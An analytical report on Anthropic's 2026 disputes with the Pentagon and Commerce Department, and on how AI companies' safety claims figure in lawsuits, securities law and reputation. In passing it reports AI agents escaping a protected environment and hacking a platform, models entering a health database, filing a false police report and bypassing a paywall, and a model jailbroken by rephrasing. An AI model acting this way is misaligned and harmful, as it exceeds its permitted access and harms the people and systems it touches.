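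Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company in a post of "corporate virtue-signaling", announced the designation, and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in the dispute, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, complied within days.

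Afterwards, on March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth relied on it when he signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In court, government lawyers gave up the broadest part of the ban. Among other assurances, they said defense contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

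### Two courts on the government's motive

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had used two laws, and one of them sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
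| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the government, 2–1 |
| Why the court thought the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

The courts could disagree about sabotage without contradicting each other, because an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", but they directly contradict each other about motive.

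Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without it. The government said that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment. Lin didn't believe this, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials cleared and praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's own memo gave as reasons that Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment.

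Her ruling permanently blocked the designation she had reviewed. MeriTalk reported that the ruling still let the Pentagon choose another supplier by lawful means, so even a complete win in court might not get Anthropic the work back.

In April, the appeals judges declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. They considered the harm to the company "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and did not want judges managing how the military gets its AI during a conflict.

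In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample reason to worry, since Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute had also arisen during an overseas military operation about whether the contract allowed Claude's use at all. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for supporting AI regulation.

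Lin had read similar incidents differently. The refusals her order discussed involved tasks from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An unnamed executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

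In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. It objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the technology will do. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, where he recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to work that way, but the government could then buy from another supplier without treating the company as a saboteur.

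The majority's argument is less convincing where it relies on AI being unpredictable. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao both raised this point at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If every supplier's model is unpredictable, the Pentagon needed another reason to exclude only Anthropic, and it cited a lack of trust.

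Here Anthropic's ethical reputation seems to have hurt it directly. Katsas cited Amodei's account of training Claude to have its own "identity, character, values, and personality" to show how the company restricts the model. Many customers might find that account reassuring, but a general may take it to mean that the software has opinions.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.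 Until the court acts, the exclusion that the panel upheld remains in effect.

### Refusal, publicity or party

Anthropic's refusal to accept a new contract clause is enough to explain why it lost the Pentagon contract. The company had presented itself as the careful lab for years without losing any Pentagon business, and the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted the clause. A supplier with no reputation for ethics would probably also have lost the work if it had refused.

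The refusal doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defense. These measures had no bearing on surveillance or autonomous weapons. They make more sense as punishment for a public fight, and the insults in both posts support that reading. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which may be one reason it found the contract a sufficient explanation.

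OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon provides a partial comparison. OpenAI announced it hours after the ban, and Sam Altman said it respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's. If the limits were the same, the Pentagon can't have banned Anthropic merely for wanting them. However, OpenAI accepted the clause allowing all lawful uses, and Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The two companies may have used similar words for different terms, in which case the comparison shows little about the government's motive.

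Amodei also blamed politics in his memo. He thought the government disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025. But loyalty to Trump was not a strict condition for Pentagon business, since xAI won its 2025 agreement weeks after Musk fell out with Trump. The judges didn't divide strictly by party either. Katsas and Rao are Trump appointees and Lin is a Biden appointee, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the ruling in the government's favor, was appointed by George H. W. Bush.

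Within weeks, parts of the government wanted Anthropic back. The company briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before announcing the model and a program for defending software in April. White House officials then held talks with Amodei about working together, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos. Anthropic had not changed its position on the two restrictions. Agencies needed its model, and that seems to have helped the company more in Washington than its reputation for caution had.

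Rivals gained less from the government's retaliation than the headlines suggested. OpenAI and later Google signed agreements with the Pentagon, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals stood to gain more from contractors' business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals could have taken much more if Lin had not suspended the measures in March.

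Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though they stood to gain if Anthropic lost.

### The June export controls

The Commerce Department order that made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 had a different trigger. Roytburg relays media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. The researchers reported this to the White House, though some reports suggest they told Anthropic first. Amazon also sells competing models, so analysts disagreed about its motives.

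Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model that can write secure code. If they were right, the government had restricted one company for something its competitors' products could also do.

The restrictions could have been retaliation, but they look more like a response to brief alarm over a particular product. The government lifted them in less than three weeks, whereas the Pentagon was still defending its designation months later. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion of retaliation when he celebrated by posting that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that each day proved it right, but he hadn't issued the order.

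Anthropic's warnings that spring may have added to the alarm, even if nobody in the Commerce Department disliked the company. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thought any company that builds something frightening enough should expect the government to step in. He suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

### Political spending

AI companies and their leaders have also tried to influence who gets elected. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored stricter AI rules. Meta set up its own groups. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards.

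The donation's timing complicates any explanation of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic donated 15 days before Trump's order, during the contract talks, and the money supported opponents of the White House's approach to AI. Trump and Hegseth didn't mention the donation in their posts, and Michael's stated reasons concerned the negotiations and the press, but it may still have hardened attitudes. A company with the same brand and the same two restrictions might have been treated less harshly if it hadn't made the donation.

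The size of the gift also suggests that Anthropic didn't expect its reputation to win over enough politicians by itself. Its opponents had no such reputation and started with at least five times as much money.

### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own federal AI safety bill in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what its published proposals would look like as legislation, so the company had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. The goodwill argument predicts this kind of access, and Anthropic had it while suing the executive branch.

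The objections came from safety advocates, who thought the draft was too weak. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Lansing was struck that the draft required an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people". It would also have overridden some state AI safety laws, while leaving states in charge of matters such as child protection and whistleblowers.

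Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers Cimino's defense point by point. Cimino compared the blocking power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and wanted courts to guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He noted that the government had already done this with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. Cimino also said that the company had taken the threshold from California law. Mowshowitz replied that the threshold had always been a compromise and that the safety side could now ask for more.

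Cimino and Mowshowitz came closest to agreeing on state laws. Cimino said that Congress should override them only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the wording. Mowshowitz agreed with the principle but didn't think the draft contained such a standard. He was also troubled that the lab would probably pick the evaluator whose findings would inform the government.

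The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against this draft than against SB 53. A lab that chooses its own evaluator and replaces stricter state rules with a federal law it helped write would be shaping regulation to suit itself. Mowshowitz thought the blocking provision put Anthropic's business interests first. Cimino defended it on political grounds, arguing that some members of Congress won't vote for any AI law that doesn't restrain the states. Both could be true. The partisan explanation fails here because the critics wanted more regulation. They judged the bill by what Anthropic had led them to expect, and they would probably have been less surprised if it had come from OpenAI.

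### What Anthropic told investors about politics

Ten days after Politico's report, Anthropic's S-1 became public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its political engagement and positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic told investors that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. The company did not name Trump, and it expected to continue its advocacy.

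Companies often warn that a change in government policy could hurt them, as The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than most because an agency had already excluded it. But the company attributed the risk to the political environment, its lobbying and its public positions together, so investors can't tell how much of the risk comes from the brand. Anthropic also complained that regulators have used its disclosures against it. If true, that would be a drawback of transparency under any government, but in the sentence Lansing quotes, the company names no regulator and gives no example.

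The political risk also changes quickly. Lansing notes that in September Amodei had a private dinner with Trump before attending his summit for AI executives. The same month, Trump mocked him online as a "perfect little angel".

Anthropic listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of the export controls and the Pentagon case among its open disputes with Washington. It also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. The inquiry is not necessarily retaliation, because the commission had investigated Anthropic before. In January 2024, under a chair appointed by President Biden, it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company to hand over information about their partnerships. To judge whether the new inquiry is retaliation, an investor would need to know whether Anthropic's rivals had received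 the same demands.

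## Safety claims as evidence in court

Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof. They make an exception for an opponent's own words, so a plaintiff can quote a chief executive's essays and interviews against the company.

Plaintiffs can use a company's safety branding as evidence against it. They can cite an assurance, such as "we test every model", if it was false. They can also cite a warning, such as "this technology could kill everyone", if it was true, to show that the company saw the danger and went ahead. Such statements can lead to liability in at least five ways.

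| Basis of the claim | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving consumers | Customers, state attorneys general | A claim likely to mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters. Customers must usually also show that they relied on it and lost money |
| Misleading investors | Shareholders, the securities regulator | A false or misleading statement about something important to investors. Outside a share offering, shareholders must also show intent or recklessness, and a resulting loss |
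| Betraying a stated purpose | Attorneys general, some donors, larger shareholders | A binding purpose, and a departure from it |
| Ignoring a foreseen danger | Injured people, public bodies, sometimes campaign groups | Harm that the company caused and knew about or should have foreseen |
| Breaking California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's own safety framework |

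### Where puffery ends

A company accused of deception often replies that its claim was puffery, the legal term for self-praise too vague for anyone to rely on. A café can advertise the best coffee in the world without having compared it with any other. But if it advertises coffee roasted that morning, the claim is either true or false, and a customer who paid extra for older coffee has grounds for complaint.

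Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, promoted the company's ethics code after a spying scandal in 2006. He resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken the code himself, and shareholders sued for fraud. The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against them in *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017). The court reasoned that an ethics code describes how a company wants its people to behave and doesn't imply that they always do. Otherwise, almost any misconduct at a company with an ethics code could become securities fraud.

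Another federal appeals court reached a similar result in 2019 in a shareholder suit against the health insurer Cigna. Regulators had stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. The shareholders cited a code of ethics that stressed integrity and annual reports in which Cigna said it had policies for complying with the rules. The judges dismissed the code as puffery. They thought the statements in the annual reports were too general to reassure anyone, especially since Cigna had also told investors that the rules were complicated and kept changing.

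BP did worse because it had made more specific claims, which investors could check. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP told investors about its progress with safety reforms and about a set of procedures it was introducing across its sites. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people. Investors alleged that the new procedures did not cover rigs BP hired from contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon. In 2012 Keith Ellison, a federal judge in Houston, threw out many of the challenged statements but let some of the specific ones go forward.

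Even then, Ellison refused to let investors who had bought BP shares before the explosion sue as a class, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, so the court saw no common way to measure what the safety claims had cost them. Anthropic's shareholders would face the same difficulty, because many of them bought for its growth.

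Three claims that an AI lab might make show how these rulings could apply:

- **"Safety is at the heart of everything we do."** This resembles Hewlett-Packard's ethics code and is probably puffery.
- **"We test every frontier model for its ability to help build biological weapons before we release it."** This resembles BP's claims about its procedures. If the lab released one model without the test, the statement was false.
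- **"We believe our safeguards keep the risk low."** This is an opinion, and an honest opinion can turn out wrong without being fraudulent. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that an opinion in a share offering can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis. If the lab's own safety team had just reported that the safeguards were failing, the lab would be in trouble.

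A vague claim about safety or ethics can lead to years of litigation, even if the company eventually wins. Goldman Sachs had told investors, in general terms, that its clients' interests came first. Shareholders sued in 2010, and the bank did not get their class action thrown out until 2023.

Anthropic may also find it harder than Hewlett-Packard to argue that nobody cared about such statements, because it warned investors that losing its reputation for safety could hurt its business. A shareholder could cite that warning to show that safety claims were important, but would still need to identify a statement specific enough to be false.

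These rulings give companies a reason to be vague. Pledges that outsiders can check are the most useful to the public, but they are also the most likely to support a lawsuit. A company that follows its lawyers' advice might replace "we will test for this before release" with "we take this seriously", and outsiders would learn less.

### How risk warnings protect a company

Stock offerings carry stricter rules than ordinary corporate statements. If an S-1 contains an important falsehood, buyers of those shares can recover losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim at most the difference between the offer price and what the shares are now worth. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. It could therefore owe buyers up to $1.1 billion for each dollar of decline below $83 that such a falsehood caused. The shares closed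 at $106.45 on November 30, so buyers had no such losses to claim at that price.

Detailed risk disclosure is the main protection against this. An investor would struggle to claim that a company hid the danger of catastrophe if the offering document described it at length. Congress has given companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore has to rely on an older doctrine, under which judges read a forecast together with the cautions around it. This gives a company a legal reason to write 69,800 words about risk, whether or not it believes AI could cause extinction.

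Warning investors that something might happen doesn't protect a company if it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. By the same reasoning, a lab whose models have already broken out of testing environments would risk a lawsuit if it told investors only that this might happen.

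Risk disclosure protects a company only against claims by its investors. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic filed an amended S-1 warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning would help Anthropic defend itself against a shareholder's lawsuit, but two days later, four nonprofits that had never owned shares in the company quoted it as evidence in a suit to stop Anthropic from building new models.

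### Promises to chatbot users

Consumer law protects people who buy a product because of a false claim about it, but few customers could show that they chose a chatbot because of the company's statements about safety. State attorneys general usually don't have to prove that anyone relied on a claim, so they pose a greater legal risk to the company.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), he accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. He also alleged that the chatbot had harmed children by giving information to school shooters, advising users about self-harm and getting young people addicted. Three months later, the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from building new models unless outsiders oversaw the work. The judge had not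 ruled on that request by mid-November.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a court order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. That may have calmed the public, but it was also a specific promise that the states could check.

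Families have also sued AI companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They mainly claimed that the product was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn users, and neither claim depends on branding. But they also accused the company of cutting short its safety testing to launch a model ahead of Google. A jury might judge this more harshly if the company had told the public it put safety first. An earlier case, over the death of a 14-year-old who used the chatbot service Character.AI, was settled in January 2026 without a jury verdict.

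Lawyers also quote a company's ideals when those ideals have no legal bearing on the case. In Lieff Cabraser's *First Amended Complaint*, authors suing Anthropic for downloading pirated books wrote that it "styles itself as a public benefit company, designed to improve humanity". A company's mission doesn't affect whether copying a book without permission is legal. The judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The mission probably made the complaint more quotable, but it doesn't explain the size of the settlement.

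### Founding promises and Musk's lawsuit

A company's purpose can bind it in ways its advertising doesn't. If someone gives money to a charity for a particular purpose, the law may treat the gift as a trust, which bars the charity's leaders from spending it on anything else. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and others of turning it into a business.

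Musk asked for up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and an end to the for-profit company. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that his money had come with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

The court never decided whether Musk's allegations against OpenAI were true. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury heard three weeks of testimony and then stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the events he complained of more than three years before filing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez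 Rogers accepted it on May 18, 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft also failed.

The time limit for suing is a serious obstacle to enforcing a founding promise. Companies tend to drift from their ideals gradually, so by the time a donor has enough evidence to sue, the deadline may have passed. OpenAI won, but the trial still harmed it by making public Brockman's personal journal and the details of the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023.

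The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had already used OpenAI's charitable purpose to obtain more than Musk did. OpenAI had to satisfy both before it could restructure in October 2025. One of their conditions was that directors of the new for-profit company consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

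Anthropic was never a charity, so the law holds it less strictly to its purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million was about 20,600 shares, which a modest fund could easily own. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

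### California's rule on false statements

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which Anthropic endorsed that year, is the only one of the five bases for a legal claim that legislators wrote specifically for AI labs. It forbids developers of frontier models to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage it. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not mislead the public about whether they do.

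The law defines catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A lab that lied about whether its chatbot was safe for teenagers would probably not break this rule, though it might break consumer law.

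A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption when they amended the bill, and they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum applies to each violation, so repeated false statements could cost more, but a lab would probably care more about the embarrassment of losing such a case than about the fine.

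Good faith is not a defense to breaking the framework itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misbehavior by any such model. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not test its reading by suing for the penalty, because only the attorney general can.

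A framework can therefore become a legal obligation even though the company wrote it voluntarily and can change it. If a lab weakens its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and from then on it must follow only the weaker version. This encourages labs to promise less, but the law limits how far they can go by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

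Some people worry that the rule on false statements will discourage honest warnings. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought that saying nothing in interviews or online was probably even safer for a company than speaking carefully. This concern is reasonable for executives' casual remarks, but a lab still has to publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The exemption for good faith should also protect an executive who honestly estimates a danger nobody can measure. A company is more likely to get into trouble by claiming that a risk is low when its own tests suggest otherwise.

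### The lawsuit that agrees with the warnings

The nonprofits that quoted Anthropic's amended S-1 were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. On November 12, 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

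Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the executives' warnings about the dangers of AI and accepts them as true: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs want to use the warnings to show that the companies knew about the dangers. Puffery is no defense to this kind of suit, because the plaintiffs don't need to show that anyone believed a false claim.

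The nonprofits quoted a statement from each company. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei put the chance of the future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned cybersecurity, biological risks and the need to keep humanity in control. The nonprofits also quoted a paper in which Google DeepMind researchers warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". That paper was safety research, so a company that publishes work on how to avoid a danger can also supply evidence that it foresaw the danger.

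The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they named five such practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property.

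What a company knew can decide a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three paint makers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The two sides in that case had to argue over what the companies knew in the first half of the twentieth century, whereas plaintiffs suing AI companies can quote living executives as evidence of what those companies knew.

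The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices. They argue that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so this argument may be stronger than it looks.

The nonprofits' harder task is to connect the warnings to something the companies have already done. Amodei's 25% figure concerns the future of AI in general, including systems that other companies might build, and is not an admission that Claude is a nuisance now. The nonprofits therefore point to recent incidents. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Other models got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the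 Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These harms are real but much smaller than the destruction of humanity, and a judge would have to make a large leap from them to order five companies to stop developing new models. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

### Calling for a slowdown in public

A company can also get into legal trouble by proposing to address the danger. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a federal antitrust suit against the four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They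 hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less. The subscribers must show that the companies made such an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained trade, and that it hurt them as customers. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable because the models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public, so the subscribers don't need to uncover a secret meeting.

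If safety claims proved an agreement between competitors, good intentions would not be much of a defense. In 1978 a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price argued before the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

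It is much less clear that the companies agreed to anything, since they could agree that a slowdown would be good without agreeing to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, which suggests that he saw the legal risk but also thought the conversations still needed permission. Altman's response was riskier for OpenAI, because he wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. Yet a company can lawfully slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in November, and OpenAI said it paused because it needed more safeguards.

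The subscribers don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which antitrust law generally permits. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The nonprofits want a court to make the companies stop, while the subscribers want to prevent them from agreeing among themselves to slow down. A company could in principle satisfy both, because obeying a court order is not an agreement with a competitor.

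### Whether silence would have protected them

There is a serious objection to the idea that Anthropic gets sued because of its brand. The nonprofits also sued Google, SpaceX and Meta. Meta did not build its brand on caution, and a fairly mild remark by Zuckerberg was all the nonprofits needed to sue it. The states' lawsuits support the same objection, since nine states sued OpenAI, whose chatbot has by far the most users, rather than the company that talks most about safety. Plaintiffs seem to choose whom to sue based on the harm and the number of people affected.

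Meta's silence protected it in the antitrust case, in which subscribers sued the four companies whose leaders had publicly supported a slowdown. Silence would also help against a charge of deception, because a company that never claimed to test its models can't have lied about testing them. Anthropic is more exposed to such a charge than a company with a different brand because it has published more specific promises.

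Staying silent helps a company much less when the question is whether it foresaw a danger. Plaintiffs can obtain internal emails and test results, and cite what competitors and independent scientists have published. A company that knew of a danger and publicly denied it may end up worse off than one that gave a warning. In 2006, a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had committed fraud by denying for decades what their own research had shown about smoking.

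A large AI company also can no longer stay completely silent about risk. California requires it to publish risk assessments, and a company that sells shares has to describe its risks to investors. Staying silent now would also not remove several of the most damaging quotations in the nonprofits' complaint. Altman made his prediction in 2015, and Musk compared AI to a demon in 2014, before either had an AI company to promote.

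The cases also differ in which companies a loss would affect. If a court found that Anthropic had misled investors about its safety testing, only Anthropic would pay. The order the nonprofits want would stop all five companies, including those that had said the least, so Anthropic would not fall behind its four main American competitors even if its warnings had helped persuade the judge.

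## Why a good reputation can attract or deflect attack

Besides lawsuits, an AI company can face boycotts by activists, demands from investors for a new strategy, and news coverage of its failures. Activists, investors and journalists all have to choose their targets, and a reputation for safety could make a company either more or less tempting.

A good reputation tends to make a company a more attractive target for critics and activists, which is called the target effect. It also tends to reduce the damage when something goes wrong, which is called the insurance effect. A company can experience both, because the target effect concerns how often critics attack and the insurance effect concerns how much damage each attack does.

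If a good reputation doubles the number of attacks on a company, it reduces the company's total losses only if it also cuts the loss per attack by more than half. Suppose critics attack an ordinary company four times a year and each attack costs it $10 million, while a company with a better reputation is attacked eight times and loses $6 million each time. The ordinary company loses $40 million a year, and the one with the better reputation loses $48 million.

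A low average loss doesn't prove that people are being lenient, though. The eight attacks could be the original four, still costing $10 million each, plus four trivial complaints that cost $2 million each and that nobody would have made against an ordinary company. The average would again be $6 million. To find an insurance effect, researchers have to compare reactions to similar failures.

### Boycotts and hedge funds

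In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) used data on corporate boycotts and found that companies with better reputations were more likely to face one, as were companies that had announced more good works in the preceding six months. King and McDonnell argue that a virtuous image makes bad behavior more noticeable, and that activists want the publicity a well-known target brings.

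Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, was not surprised by the result for reputation, since reputation mostly reflects commercial success and visibility. Gilad found the result for announcements more troubling, unless activists recognized the announcements as empty rhetoric. They would then be punishing companies for behaving worse than they claimed rather than for behaving well. Companies that expect trouble may also announce good works to prevent it, which would produce the same pattern.

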